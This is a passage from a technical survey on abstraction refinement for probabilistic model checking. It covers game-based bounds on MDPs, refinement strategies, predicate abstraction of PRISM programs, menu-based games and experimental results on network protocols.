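| Bound | Limit from below | Limit from above |
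|---|---|---|
| Lower, on the minimum | 0 | 0.2 |
| Upper, on the minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lower, on the maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper, on the maximum | 0.8 | 1 |

The cause is the "move" loop. "Move" is worth whatever A is worth, so an estimate for A that is too high may never be corrected. The fix is to cap the loop's value at that of the best exit available to a maximising player. When both players minimise, there is no such player, and the cap is 0. When only the abstraction player maximises, its only exit is a3, worth 0.2. When both maximise, the best exit is a2's attempt, worth 0.8. With these caps, the limits from above equal the true values. In an MDP, a tool can find all such loops beforehand and shrink each to a single state, but in a game the exits that count depend on how the players value them, so the tool has to recompute the caps as its estimates change.

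Another check takes less computation and starts from guessed values. If one pass of the rule raises none of them, they are valid upper bounds. The sequence from 0 starts below the guesses, and since larger inputs never give smaller outputs, it can never exceed them. For the failing machine, a guess of 0.51 passes because 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.51 = 0.50998. A guess of 0.49 fails because the pass raises it to 0.49002. The guess of 0.2 for the upper bound on A's minimum passes without any analysis of loops.

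For MDPs, Storm can also compute in exact fractions, as Hensel and colleagues describe, which removes rounding errors as well.

### Infinite expected rewards

The same four rules give expected rewards if the reward of the chosen action is added to $E_\mu(x)$ and the target's value is fixed at 0. Kattenbelt and colleagues define the reward of a run that never reaches the target as infinite, so the expected reward is finite only if runs reach the target with probability 1.

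Spurious loops can loosen bounds on expected time more than bounds on probabilities. Suppose every action in the five-state example takes one unit of time, and goal and fail are merged into a single target, "done". From a1, the shortest expected time is 1, for trying at once, and the longest is 3, for moving twice and then trying. The game with the groups A and done gives exactly 1 for the minimum. For the maximum it gives the interval [1, ∞], because two cooperating players can keep the token in A forever. This interval is correct, but it puts no upper limit on how long the system can take.

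A solver has to detect such cases in advance, so Kattenbelt and colleagues compute probabilities first. They set the value to infinity wherever the player who wants a low reward cannot guarantee reaching the target with probability 1, and they iterate only on the rest.

A tool should remove loops with zero reward before it starts to iterate, because they can make the iteration return a minimum that is too low. Take a state with two actions, one that returns to the same state with reward 0 and one that finishes with reward 1. Every run that finishes has a total reward of 1 and every other run has a total of infinity, so the minimum is 1. The iteration starts at 0, computes min(0 + 0, 1 + 0) = 0 and stays there. Actions without a reward are common. In the Zeroconf model, for instance, only the passing of time has one.

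### How hard the game is

The cooperative bounds take polynomial time to compute because each only requires solving an MDP. The inner bounds require solving the game itself, which is a simple stochastic game. *Polytopal Stochastic Games* (2025) cites Anne Condon's result that deciding whether the value of such a game is at least *q* is in both NP and coNP. Both a "yes" and a "no" answer therefore have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A proof of "yes" is a pure memoryless strategy for the player who wants to reach the target. Fixing that strategy turns the game into an MDP, and linear programming shows whether the opponent can push the probability below *q*. A proof of "no" is a pure memoryless strategy for the opponent.

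Checking a strategy is therefore easy, but nobody has found a polynomial-time way to produce one. A problem in both NP and coNP is unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, because that would make the two classes equal, which most researchers doubt. Simple stochastic games and stochastic parity games, a richer family in which the winner depends on what happens infinitely often, can be translated into each other in polynomial time (*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025)). A polynomial-time algorithm for either would therefore solve both in polynomial time.

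Chen and Li (2026), in *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, credit Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first deterministic algorithm that takes less than exponential time. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions*, then reduced the time to quasipolynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

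Both results treat the game as a fixed-point problem. One pass of value iteration maps a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1 to another such list, and a slight discount on future rounds makes this map a contraction, meaning that it always brings two lists closer together. The discount may have to be exponentially small, in which case plain iteration needs exponentially many passes. Soleymani and Farina instead keep a cube that contains the fixed point. In each step they find, for every coordinate, which of the two opposite faces can safely move inwards, and they shorten each side of the cube to seven eighths of its length. The number of steps is small, and nearly all the computation goes into choosing the faces. The algorithm chooses them by solving problems with half as many coordinates and combining many weak answers by majority vote. For the precision that games need, the total time is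 $\exp(O(\log^3 d))$.

Their October 2026 preprint leaves the polynomial-time question open. At the same time, OpenAI released preprints with quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games, including stochastic ones, which are equivalent to simple stochastic games. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that by 10 October three proofs in that large release had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, though they do not single out the proofs on games.

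The older methods remain relevant in practice. *A Generic Strategy Improvement Method for Simple Stochastic Games* (2021) lists three: value iteration, quadratic programming and strategy improvement. Strategy improvement starts with some strategy for one player, computes the opponent's best reply (an MDP problem), changes every move that could be better, and repeats. To compute the lower bound on the maximum in the example, suppose the MDP player starts by moving whenever it can. The abstraction player replies by always picking a1, which gives a value of 0. An attempt in a1 or a2 is worth more, so the MDP player switches to "try" in both. The best reply is now a3, with value 0.2, and "move" is no longer worth more than an attempt, so the method stops. Each strategy along the way gives a usable policy and a valid bound, provided the solver handles the MDP soundly. The number of rounds can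 be exponential in bad cases, but *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) describes the method as remarkably efficient in practice for a related family of games without chance.

### The bounds on a network protocol

The Zeroconf case study shows how tight the bounds can be on a model of realistic size. The joining device sends four probes at two-second intervals to ask whether its address is taken, and starts again with a new address if a host objects. Messages can get lost, so the device may end up with an address already in use. With 8 hosts and 32 addresses, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used a hand-made partition to reduce the model from 432,185 states to 881, then solved both models and compared the results.

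| 8 hosts, 32 addresses | Lower bound | Exact value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum expected time (seconds) | 8.2538 | 8.3379 | 8.5110 |
| Maximum expected time (seconds) | 8.2871 | 8.5254 | 8.7109 |
| Minimum probability of ending with a free address | 0.99985420 | 0.99996896 | 0.99999949 |

The bounds on the minimum expected time are 0.26 seconds apart, about 3 per cent of the value. This is precise enough to show that the protocol takes between eight and nine seconds on average, but not whether message delays, the choices in this model, affect that average. The true minimum and maximum differ by 0.19 seconds, but their intervals overlap, so the game alone cannot rule out that they are equal.

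The gap for the probability is only 0.000145, but that is large compared with the true probability of ending with an address already in use, which is about 3.1 in 100,000. The game's upper bound on this failure probability is 14.6 in 100,000, nearly five times as high, and its lower bound is 0.05 in 100,000, about 60 times too low. The bounds are tight enough to prove that every policy finds a free address with probability at least 0.9998, but not at least 0.9999, although that is also true.

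With 64 addresses instead of 32, the interval for the minimum expected time narrows from 0.26 to 0.11 seconds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that the device is then less likely to pick an address in use, so the other hosts, which the partition represents only coarsely, have less effect on the result. They used only 8 hosts because they wanted exact values for comparison, and they expected the game to work for much larger networks. However, their prototype still had to build the full model before building the game.

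## Refining the partition until the bounds meet

The bounds from a single game are often too far apart to be useful. In the five-state example, the maximum probability of reaching goal from a1 is 0.8, but the game that puts a1, a2 and a3 into one group A gives only the interval [0.2, 0.8]. A finer partition never loosens a bound and may tighten it, so Kattenbelt and colleagues build and solve one game after another:

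1. Start with a coarse partition and a tolerance ε.
2. Build the game for the current partition.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability for every group.
4. If the gap is smaller than ε, stop and return the bounds.
5. Otherwise split some of the groups and go back to step 2.

In step 4, the user can test either the gap of the group that contains the initial state or the largest gap of any group. A user who only wants to know whether a failure probability can exceed 0.01 can stop earlier, as soon as the lower bound is above 0.01 or the upper bound is at most 0.01.

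### Reusing earlier results

The loop may solve hundreds of games, each only slightly finer than the one before. Kattenbelt and colleagues use two optimizations to avoid solving every game from scratch.

After a refinement, value iteration for the lower bound can start from the old lower bounds instead of from 0, with each new group inheriting the bound of the group it came from. These values are never too high, because a finer partition never lowers a lower bound, so the iteration only has to make up the remaining difference. Value iteration for the upper bound then starts from the new lower bound. The old upper bound would often be closer, but it is not a safe start, because value iteration from above can get stuck on loops such as "move".

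A solver that restarts in this way should keep the moves it recorded for the previous game until it finds strictly better ones. Suppose a1 and a2 share a group whose lower bound on the maximum is 0.5, and a split elsewhere leaves that bound unchanged. The iteration restarts at 0.5, so "try" and "move" look equally good in a1 from the first pass. If the solver then records "move", its policy may never choose "try".

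The solver can also save work by freezing a group once its lower and upper bounds coincide. Every state in the group then has exactly that value, so the solver never has to update or split the group again. Freezing makes it more important to compute the upper bounds reliably, because if the iteration stops too early and an upper bound comes out too low, the two bounds may seem to coincide, and no later step will correct the error.

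On the largest model in each of their five case studies, the economies made the numerical solution between 1.5 and 8 times faster.

### Two ways to split a group

The MDP player maximises in both bounds on the maximum, while the abstraction player minimises for the lower bound and maximises for the upper one. The gap between the bounds therefore exists only because the abstraction player has different states to choose from. *Automated Quantitative Software Verification* (Kattenbelt, 2010), a thesis on checking programs with random behaviour, bases refinement on the same observation and improves the game by taking choices away from the abstraction player.

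Let $l_v$ and $u_v$ be the lower and upper bounds on the maximum for group *v*. Looking one round ahead from a concrete state *s* in *v* gives two numbers,

$$L(s) = \max_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(l), \qquad U(s) = \max_{\mu \in Steps(s)} E_\mu(u).$$

The lower bound $l_v$ is the smallest L(s) in the group, and the upper bound $u_v$ is the largest U(s). A state attains the lower bound if $L(s) = l_v$, and it attains the upper bound if $U(s) = u_v$. In group A, L is 0.5 for a1, 0.8 for a2 and 0.2 for a3, so the lower bound is 0.2 and only a3 attains it. U is 0.8 for a1 and a2 and 0.2 for a3, so the upper bound is 0.8 and both a1 and a2 attain it, a1 by moving and a2 by trying.

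**Strategy-based refinement** compares the abstraction player's picks for the two bounds. The solver finds a pair of strategies, one for each player, that attains the lower bound and another pair that attains the upper bound. If the abstraction player's two picks differ in a group, the refinement splits it into up to three groups: the states with the same lifted choices as the lower pick, those with the same lifted choices as the upper pick, and the rest. In A, the lower pick is a3 and the upper pick is a2, which leaves a1 on its own. All three working states are now separate, and the next game gives exactly 0.8 for a1.

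The reasoning is similar to abstraction refinement without probabilities. The true value lies between two different bounds, so at least one pair of strategies must rely on spurious behaviour, and the strategies' choices indicate where to look for it. But the solver never has to list a set of runs as a counterexample.

**Value-based refinement** uses all the states that attain each bound. It splits a group into up to four parts, according to whether each state attains only the lower bound, only the upper bound, both or neither. It takes two splits on the example.

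| Groups of working states | Bounds for a1 | States that attain the lower bound in a1's group | States that attain the upper bound in a1's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, a3} | [0.2, 0.8] | a3 | a1, a2 |
| {a1, a2}, {a3} | [0.5, 0.8] | a1 | a1, a2 |
| {a1}, {a2}, {a3} | [0.8, 0.8] | a1 | a1 |

In the second game, "move" from a2 leads to {a3}, which has value 0.2, while "move" from a1 leads back to its own group. If the abstraction player always picks a1, the MDP player can do no better than "try", so the lower bound is 0.5. State a1 attains both bounds, but a2 attains only the upper one, so the second split separates them.

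The second game also shows how the strategy-based method can get stuck. Both a1 and a2 have U = 0.8, but an abstraction player who always picks a1 does not reach 0.8, because "move" then never leaves the group. Kattenbelt warns in a footnote that a strategy made up only of such locally best picks may fail to attain the upper bound. If the method starts from this partition and the solver breaks the tie in favour of a1, the upper and lower picks are both a1, so the method finds nothing to split, although the gap is still 0.3. Keeping a recorded pick until a strictly better one turns up avoids this too. In the first pass from 0, a2 is worth 0.8 and a1 only 0.5, so the solver records a2 and keeps it. The value-based method compares sets of states, so the tie does not affect it.

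Both methods keep identical states together. If a3 is replaced by 1,000 copies, each with "try" as its only action and a 0.2 probability of success, and "move" from a2 leads to each copy with probability 0.001, then all the copies have the same lifted choices and share one vertex of the MDP player. The strategy-based method splits the group of 1,002 working states into {a1}, {a2} and the set of copies. The value-based method reaches the same three groups in two splits. These three groups, plus goal and fail, are enough to get the exact answer for the 1,004-state model.

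### Why the loop stops, and when it does not

As long as some group has a gap between its bounds, both methods split at least one group. Strategy-based refinement does so because the abstraction player must pick different states for the two bounds in at least one group. If it picked the same states for both, fixing those picks would leave the MDP player with an ordinary MDP. The MDP player maximises in both cases, so the lower and upper bounds would both equal the maximum value of that MDP, and there would be no gap.

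The value-based method needs one more step. Suppose that in every group the same states attain both bounds. Take a pair of strategies that attains the upper bounds *u*, and fix the abstraction player's picks. Each picked state also attains the lower bound, so one pass of the MDP player's update rule leaves the lower bounds *l* unchanged. Values that a pass does not raise are valid upper bounds on what value iteration from 0 can reach, so the MDP player cannot get more than *l* against these picks. Yet the same picks let it get *u*. Hence *u* is no larger than *l*, and again there is no gap. (Freezing does not affect either argument, because a frozen group contributes the same number to both bounds.)

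Each step therefore adds at least one group. A model with *n* states cannot have more than *n* groups, and when every state has its own group, the bounds are exact. A loop that starts from *k* groups therefore ends after at most *n* − *k* splits, apart from numerical error. The value-based run above takes the maximum of 5 − 3 = 2 splits. This limit is of little use for large models, since it allows about two million steps for a model with two million states.

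The argument also covers infinite models with finitely many bisimulation classes, provided the first partition keeps bisimilar states together. Bisimilar states have the same lifted choices in any partition that keeps all bisimilar states together. Neither method splits states with the same lifted choices, so every later partition keeps bisimilar states together too. With *m* classes, there can never be more than *m* groups, so a loop that starts with *k* groups stops after at most *m* − *k* splits. At the latest, it stops when each group is a single bisimulation class, where the game is exact.

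The loop may never end if there are infinitely many classes. One example is a counter that starts at 1, goes up by one with probability 2/3 and down by one with probability 1/3, and stops at the target, 0. It reaches 0 from the value *n* with probability $1/2^n$, so no two values behave alike. If the first partition groups 2 with all larger numbers, the abstraction player attains the upper bound by always picking 2 and the lower bound by picking a larger number. The loop splits off 2, then 3, then 4, and so on. The lower bound for the starting value rises from 1/3 to 3/7 to 7/15 and approaches the true value of 1/2, but the upper bound stays at 1.

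No other finite partition of the counter gives a better upper bound. The abstraction player can always pick the smallest number in the current group, and a step down from there leads to a group with a smaller minimum. Because there are finitely many groups, an unbroken run of steps down to 0 has at least some fixed positive probability from every group, so it eventually happens.

Some refinement methods may handle the counter better, but none can handle every program because, as Kattenbelt notes, non-trivial properties of programs are undecidable in general.

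### What the 2010 experiments found

Kattenbelt and colleagues tested both methods on 22 models from five families of protocols, all taken from the collection of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They wrote the prototype in Java. Every run began with their usual three groups and continued until the gap between the bounds for the initial states was less than 0.01 per cent of the upper bound.

For Zeroconf, they computed the minimum probability that the new device configures itself correctly. For WLAN and CSMA/CD, the wireless and Ethernet protocols for sharing a communication channel, they computed the minimum probability that a station's backoff counter, which grows after collisions, reaches a given limit. For FireWire, a protocol that chooses one of two devices as leader, and for a randomised consensus protocol, they computed the maximum expected time to finish. The table gives the largest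 model in each family.

| Model | Concrete states | Strategy-based: final groups | Steps | Value-based: final groups | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 8 hosts, 128 addresses | 2,092,513 | 1,720 | 217 | 855 | 128 |
| WLAN, backoff limit 5 | 1,295,218 | 5,569 | 406 | 3,605 | 406 |
| CSMA/CD, backoff limit 7 | 2,221,189 | 3,297 | 266 | 3,176 | 267 |
| FireWire, delay 240 ns | 84,152 | 7,956 | 203 | 5,572 | 2,379 |
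| Consensus, 5 processes, K = 16 | 1,257,216 | 9,987 | 282 | 4,144 | 1,027 |

The reductions are large but uneven. Zeroconf shrinks by a factor of about 2,450 and FireWire by a factor of 15. Kattenbelt and colleagues describe reductions of up to four orders of magnitude, which rounds up the Zeroconf figure. The abstractions also differ in how they grow with the model. When the number of Zeroconf addresses rises from 32 to 128, the model becomes nearly four times as large, while the abstraction stays between 855 and 883 groups. In the consensus protocol, raising the parameter K from 2 to 16 multiplies both the states (from 173,056 to 1,257,216) and the groups (from 566 to 4,144) by 7.3, so the abstraction remains about 300 times smaller than the model.

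Automatic refinement also compared well with partitions made by hand. For Zeroconf with 4 hosts and 64 addresses, the value-based method ended with 676 groups, against 737 in the hand-made partition of 2006. For the smallest FireWire model, it ended with 910 groups, against 1,212 states in an abstraction that had taken researchers four manual refinement steps and several complex proofs.

The value-based method ended with fewer groups than the strategy-based one in all 22 runs. It needed fewer steps only on Zeroconf, and about the same number on WLAN and CSMA/CD. On the largest FireWire model it took nearly twelve times as many steps and ran for 7,681 seconds, compared with 833 for the strategy-based method. The five-state example shows one way this can happen, since the value-based method first kept a1 and a2 together and had to separate them later. The strategy-based method also took fewer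 steps on the consensus protocol, but its larger games made it slower on the biggest model, where it took 39,803 seconds and the value-based method took 34,133.

The loop was slower than checking the full model directly in PRISM. The next table breaks down the time, in seconds, of the run that Kattenbelt and colleagues reported in detail for each of the same five models. Splitting the groups took less than 16 seconds in every case.

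| Model | Whole loop | Building the games | Solving them | Direct check in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 3,300 | 3,287 | 7 | 270 |
| WLAN | 4,625 | 4,300 | 321 | 90 |
| CSMA/CD | 3,580 | 3,322 | 241 | 134 |
| FireWire | 833 | 151 | 681 | 25 |
| Consensus | 34,133 | 21,837 | 12,278 | 14,956 |

The prototype first had PRISM build the whole MDP, then constructed a new game from it in every step, which took about 26 seconds per step on Zeroconf. Kattenbelt and colleagues argue that this overhead will disappear once a tool builds the games directly from a high-level description of the system, and that the aim was never to beat PRISM on models it can already handle. The Zeroconf figures support their argument, because refining and solving took 13 seconds, against 270 for the direct check. But on WLAN, CSMA/CD and FireWire, solving the games alone took longer than checking the full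 model, and on the consensus protocol it saved only about a sixth of the time. Faster construction would not by itself have made the loop much faster than direct checking on these models, though it could still make larger ones possible by saving memory.

The choice of tolerance also makes the Zeroconf result look better than it is. In the 2006 case study, with 8 hosts and 32 addresses, the minimum probability of ending with a free address was about 0.99997. An interval of [0.99991, 1] would pass the 0.01 per cent test, but it would only place the chance of ending with a wrong address between 0 and 9 in 100,000, when the true figure is about 3 in 100,000. If the user asks for the maximum probability of failure instead, the same test requires a far narrower interval, and the loop may need many more groups.

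### When a run stalls

A run can still make progress after the gap has stayed the same for several steps. In the CSMA/CD and consensus runs that Kattenbelt and colleagues plotted, the bounds for the initial state sometimes stayed constant and then jumped. They explain that refinement tries to improve the bounds of all states, so some steps don't improve those of the initial state. The same happens with the minimum in the five-state example. Value-based refinement first splits off a3, but the interval for a1 stays at [0, 0.2] because "move" can still loop between a1 and a2. The next split separates a1 from a2 and gives exactly 0.2.

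A stall is more worrying if the number of groups keeps rising while each step splits off only one or two states. Suppose a group consists of 1,000 states that can only try, with success probabilities from 0.2 to 0.200999 in increments of 0.000001. One state attains the lower bound and another the upper, so both methods split off these two and leave the other 998 together. Each method needs 450 steps to bring the remaining group's gap below 0.0001 and creates 900 groups with one state each.

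A less strict test of which states attain a bound can avoid this. If every state in the lower half of the group's range counts as attaining the lower bound and every other state as attaining the upper one, each step splits each group in two, and four steps, giving 16 groups, are enough. Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues (2014), in *MeGARA*, apply a related idea to Markov automata, which add random delays to choices and chance. Besides comparing the strategies behind the two bounds, they measure how close a strategy comes to the optimal one, which they found leads to coarser splits. They also start at low precision and raise it repeatedly, which speeds up the early steps.

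Another warning sign is that the abstraction player has almost no choices left but the gap is still too wide. If every group has only one set of lifted choices, the partition is a bisimulation and cannot be improved. Most final games in Kattenbelt's experiments on programs were close to this point. For one property of a network time protocol client, the final game had 55,343 abstract states and 62,415 options for the abstraction player, or about 1.1 per state. That run succeeded, but the abstraction could only have been slightly smaller than a bisimulation. If the abstraction of a finite model gets this close to the bisimulation quotient and is still large, a looser tolerance may help. Otherwise, it may be quicker to reduce the model by bisimulation or to check it directly.

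Sometimes the loop splits the wrong groups. Suppose a1 has its own group and a2 and a3 share another. The interval for a1's maximum is [0.5, 0.8], but the abstraction player has no choice in {a1}, so the gap must come from {a2, a3}. Kattenbelt calls an abstract state refinable if the abstraction player has an option there that fails to attain one of the bounds. Among the refinable states, a tool can split the one with the widest gap or the one nearest the initial state. In one experiment on the network utility ping, the nearest-state heuristic finished in 22 seconds, while the widest-gap heuristic had not finished after 600. With a different rule for passing new conditions back through the program, the widest-gap heuristic finished in 520 seconds and the nearest-state heuristic ran out of time.

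Researchers still choose such priorities by experiment. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) applies abstraction refinement to families of related Markov chains. Earlier work on such families ranked the states to refine by the expected number of visits multiplied by the probability of reaching the goal from there. The 2026 method cannot use this ranking because its computation of conditional probabilities does not produce a goal probability for every state. Based on preliminary tests, it always refines the state furthest from the initial one, the opposite of Kattenbelt's nearest-state rule.

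The loop can also treat the two players' vertices separately. Katoen and Sher, in *Modal Stochastic Games*, mark transitions as possible or required and refine the states in two nested loops, one for each player. When the tool works on program code, it makes a split by adding a condition on the program's variables.

A better first partition can save many refinement steps. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* derives one from the causes of the property. The method first computes which states satisfy the property, violate it or come close to either. It then finds minimal sets of conditions on the variables, such as "the battery is at most 1", that guarantee such an outcome, and groups the states that meet the same conditions. In its July 2026 evaluation, abstract models built as stochastic games gave the best results, and partitions based on states close to satisfying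 the property were usually the best. The method must analyse the whole MDP before it can abstract it, but conditions found on a small version of the model can be reused on a larger one, which often worked in the evaluation.

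## Building the game from program code instead of from the full model

The prototype used in the 2010 experiments constructed the full MDP before it built any game, so it could only handle models that fit in memory, which need abstraction least. A program with two 32-bit integer variables has 2<sup>64</sup> (about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>) combinations of values. That is too many for any tool to list, but a tool can build the game from the program's code, which may be only ten lines long.

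In *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM*, Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) built the game from code written in PRISM's input language. They used predicate abstraction, which groups states by the truth values of chosen conditions (predicates) on the program's variables.

### From a command to a formula

A PRISM program consists of variables and guarded commands. A guarded command has a guard, which is a condition on the variables, and one or more updates, each with a probability. The command below describes a random walk, with *x′* standing for the new value of *x*:

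$$0 < x < N \;\longrightarrow\; 0.5 : x' = x - 1 \;\;+\;\; 0.5 : x' = x + 1.$$

The predicates *x* = 0 and *x* = *N* divide the values from 0 to *N* into three groups: {0}, {*N*} and a middle group with everything else. If *N* is 1,000,000, the middle group has 999,999 states. To find their lifted distributions, the tool writes one formula:

$$\begin{aligned} &x \ne 0 \,\wedge\, x \ne N \,\wedge\, 0 < x < N \,\wedge\, y_1 = x - 1 \,\wedge\, y_2 = x + 1 \\ &\wedge\, (a_1 \Leftrightarrow y_1 = 0) \,\wedge\, (b_1 \Leftrightarrow y_1 = N) \,\wedge\, (a_2 \Leftrightarrow y_2 = 0) \,\wedge\, (b_2 \Leftrightarrow y_2 = N). \end{aligned}$$

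The first line places *x* in the middle group, requires the guard to hold, and names the two possible new values $y_1$ and $y_2$. The second line records whether each predicate holds for each new value. The tool passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values to make a formula over numbers and other data true. Each time the solver finds a combination of $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$, the tool adds a condition that excludes it and calls the solver again.

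| Call | A value of *x* that fits | True among $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2$ | Lifted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $a_1$ | {0} 0.5, middle 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | none | middle 1 |
| 3 | 999,999 | $b_2$ | middle 0.5, {*N*} 0.5 |
| 4 | no solution | | |

Four calls cover all 999,999 states, and the number of calls is the same for every *N* ≥ 4. The abstraction player has three options in the middle group, one for each distribution.

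The formula has to cover both updates at once. Separate queries would show that a step down leads to {0} or the middle, and that a step up leads to the middle or {*N*}. Combining these results gives four distributions, including one that assigns probability 0.5 to each of {0} and {*N*}. No state has this distribution, because *x* would have to be 1 and 999,999 at the same time.

### Several commands at once

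Most programs have several commands, which makes the full game harder to build. A vertex of the MDP player is the set of lifted distributions from all the commands available in a concrete state, so the tool has to work out which outcomes of different commands are possible in the same concrete state.

Wachter and Zhang, in *Best Probabilistic Transformers*, use a program with integer variables *s*, *x* and *y* and two commands to illustrate how large the game can get. Command *a* is available when *s* = 0. It sets *s* to 1 and copies *y* into *x*. Command *b* is available when *s* = 0 and *x* > 10, and either leaves *s* at 0 or sets it to 2, with probability 0.5 each. The predicates record the value of *s* and whether *x* is negative, zero or positive. In the group with *s* = 0 and *x* > 0, command *a* can lead to three groups, depending on the unknown sign of *y*, and *b* may or may not be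 available. Every combination is possible, so this group alone needs 3 × 2 = 6 vertices for the MDP player. A group with ten commands, each with three independent outcomes, would need 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 vertices.

The 2008 tool first uses the solver to find which sets of commands can be available together, then writes a formula for each set. Kattenbelt and colleagues found that most of these sets occurred only in states that the program never reaches. They therefore made the tool start from the initial group and examine only groups that the game can reach. This change was essential in all three of their case studies, which were Zeroconf, a sliding window protocol that sends data frames over unreliable channels, and a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon that brings a ring of processes back to a correct state after an error. The table gives times in seconds.

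| Model | Concrete states | Direct check in PRISM | Abstract states | Abstracting the whole program | Abstracting by module | Solving the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 10 frames | 987,136 | 153 | 964 | 126 | 336 | 0.43 |
| Sliding window, 20 frames | no result | no result | 2,074 | 334 | 1,201 | 3.45 |
| Zeroconf, 8 hosts | 838,905 | 1,400 | 1,581 | 6,370 | 785 | 209 |
| Israeli and Jalfon, 20 processes | 1,048,575 | 8.51 | 627 | 1,090,000 | not possible | 0.02 |

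The tool handled models of the sliding window protocol that were too large for the 2006 prototype. On the Israeli and Jalfon protocol, it took nearly 13 days, compared with 8.5 seconds for a direct check. Working from the program saved no work there because the solver had to consider every concrete state to construct the abstract commands.

The Zeroconf game has 1,581 abstract states. In 2006, a partition based on the same idea gave 881 for the same model. The new game is probably larger because the solver includes every combination of values that fits the predicates, even if the protocol cannot reach it.

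PRISM programs consist of modules, each with its own variables, and the tool can also abstract each module separately. For Zeroconf, this cut the abstraction time from 6,370 to 785 seconds. For the sliding window protocol, it slowed the process down, because each module's abstraction has to allow any message in any order. Separate abstraction can also add spurious behaviour, since one module may behave as if *x* were 2 while another behaves as if it were not. According to Kattenbelt and colleagues, this cannot happen if the predicates capture, for each module, everything about the other modules' variables that affects its own steps.

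### Letting the MDP player go first

Wachter and Zhang avoid the combinations by reversing the order of moves. In their game, which later papers call menu-based, the MDP player first picks a command that is available in at least one state of the group. The abstraction player then picks a concrete state, which determines the command's outcome. The tool can therefore examine one command at a time. In the example with *s*, *x* and *y*, the group needs two vertices instead of six. With ten commands and three outcomes each, the tool makes 10 × 4 = 40 solver calls. The full game takes 59,050 calls if the tool enumerates the combinations one by one.

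The abstraction player may pick a state in which the chosen command isn't available. The token then moves to an extra vertex that ends the play with the worst result for the MDP player. This vertex counts as missing the target when the MDP player is trying to reach it, and as reaching the target when the MDP player is trying to avoid it.

The five-state example shows why the penalty is necessary. As a program, it has a variable *i* for the position (1, 2 or 3) and two commands, "try" and "move", where "move" has the guard *i* ≤ 2. "Try" can be a single command if its updates depend on *i*: with probability 0.2 it succeeds, with 0.3 it succeeds if *i* ≤ 2, with 0.3 it succeeds if *i* = 2, and with 0.2 it fails. This gives success probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, as before. Without the penalty, an MDP player who wants to avoid the goal could choose "move" forever, and the upper bound on the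 minimum would be 0, which is wrong because the true minimum is 0.2.

With the penalty, all four bounds are valid, but one of them is looser than in the full game.

| Bound for the group {a1, a2, a3} | Full game | Menu-based game |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, on the minimum | 0 | 0 |
| Upper, on the minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lower, on the maximum | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Upper, on the maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the full game, the MDP player sees that the state is a2 and can avoid the good attempt by moving. In the menu-based game, it has to choose a command first. If it picks "try", the abstraction player picks a2, which succeeds with probability 0.8. If it picks "move", the abstraction player picks a3, where "move" isn't available, and the penalty counts as 1.

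For the two inner bounds, the menu-based game can only be looser, because choosing with less information never helps the MDP player. For the lower bound on the maximum, the inequality is

$$\max_{c}\, \min_{s \in v}\, E_{c,s}(x) \;\le\; \min_{s \in v}\, \max_{c}\, E_{c,s}(x),$$

where $E_{c,s}(x)$ is the value of command *c* in state *s*, or 0 if the command isn't available there. For the outer bounds, both players minimise or both maximise, so the order of moves makes no difference, and Wachter and Zhang prove that these two bounds are exactly as tight as in the full game.

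The menu-based game also depends on how the program is written. If the programmer splits "try" into three commands with the guards *i* = 1, *i* = 2 and *i* = 3, no command is available in all three states. The upper bound on the minimum then rises to 1 and the lower bound on the maximum falls to 0, while the full game stays the same.

Refinement can recover the lost precision. If the abstraction player's choice leads to the penalty, Wachter and Zhang add the guard of the command as a new predicate. In the two-command version, the guard *i* ≤ 2 splits the group into {a1, a2} and {a3}. The bounds for a1 become [0, 0.2] on the minimum and [0.5, 0.8] on the maximum, the same as in the full game for that partition.

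### Why the full game is the most precise

Wachter and Zhang also prove that no sound abstraction can be more precise than the full game for a given partition. Their proof uses the best transformer, the most precise single step described earlier. For upper bounds, this transformer is α∘*f*∘γ, where γ gives each concrete state its group's value, *f* performs one step of value iteration on the concrete MDP, and α keeps the largest result in each group.

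Now let *g* be any rule that updates the numbers of the groups directly. It is sound if its result is never lower than what the concrete step produces, that is, if $f(\gamma(x)) \le \gamma(g(x))$ for every list *x* of group numbers. Taking the largest number in each group on both sides gives

$$\alpha(f(\gamma(x))) \;\le\; \alpha(\gamma(g(x))) \;=\; g(x).$$

The best transformer is therefore at least as tight as any other sound rule. For lower bounds, α keeps the smallest number instead and the inequalities reverse. Wachter and Zhang show that each of the game's four update rules is the best transformer for its bound. Applying a tighter rule repeatedly also gives a tighter limit, so the game's final bounds are at least as tight as those from any other sound rule.

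The result covers methods that reduce each group to one number after every step. Computing several steps on the concrete states before doing so can give tighter bounds. In the five-state example, three concrete steps give every working state a minimum of 0.2, because no run can move more than twice. Reducing the group to one number only after these three steps would raise the lower bound on the minimum from 0 to its true value.

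### The experiments with PASS

Wachter and Zhang added the menu-based game to version 2.0 of PASS, a tool for programs in a variant of PRISM's language that also allows unbounded integer and real variables. PASS 1.0 used an abstraction that merged the players into one, so it usually gave no useful lower bound on a maximum probability. They compared the two versions on models of wireless and Ethernet protocols (WLAN and CSMA), the bounded retransmission protocol (BRP) and a sliding window protocol. They counted PASS 2.0 as successful if its bounds were less than 10<sup>−6</sup> apart.

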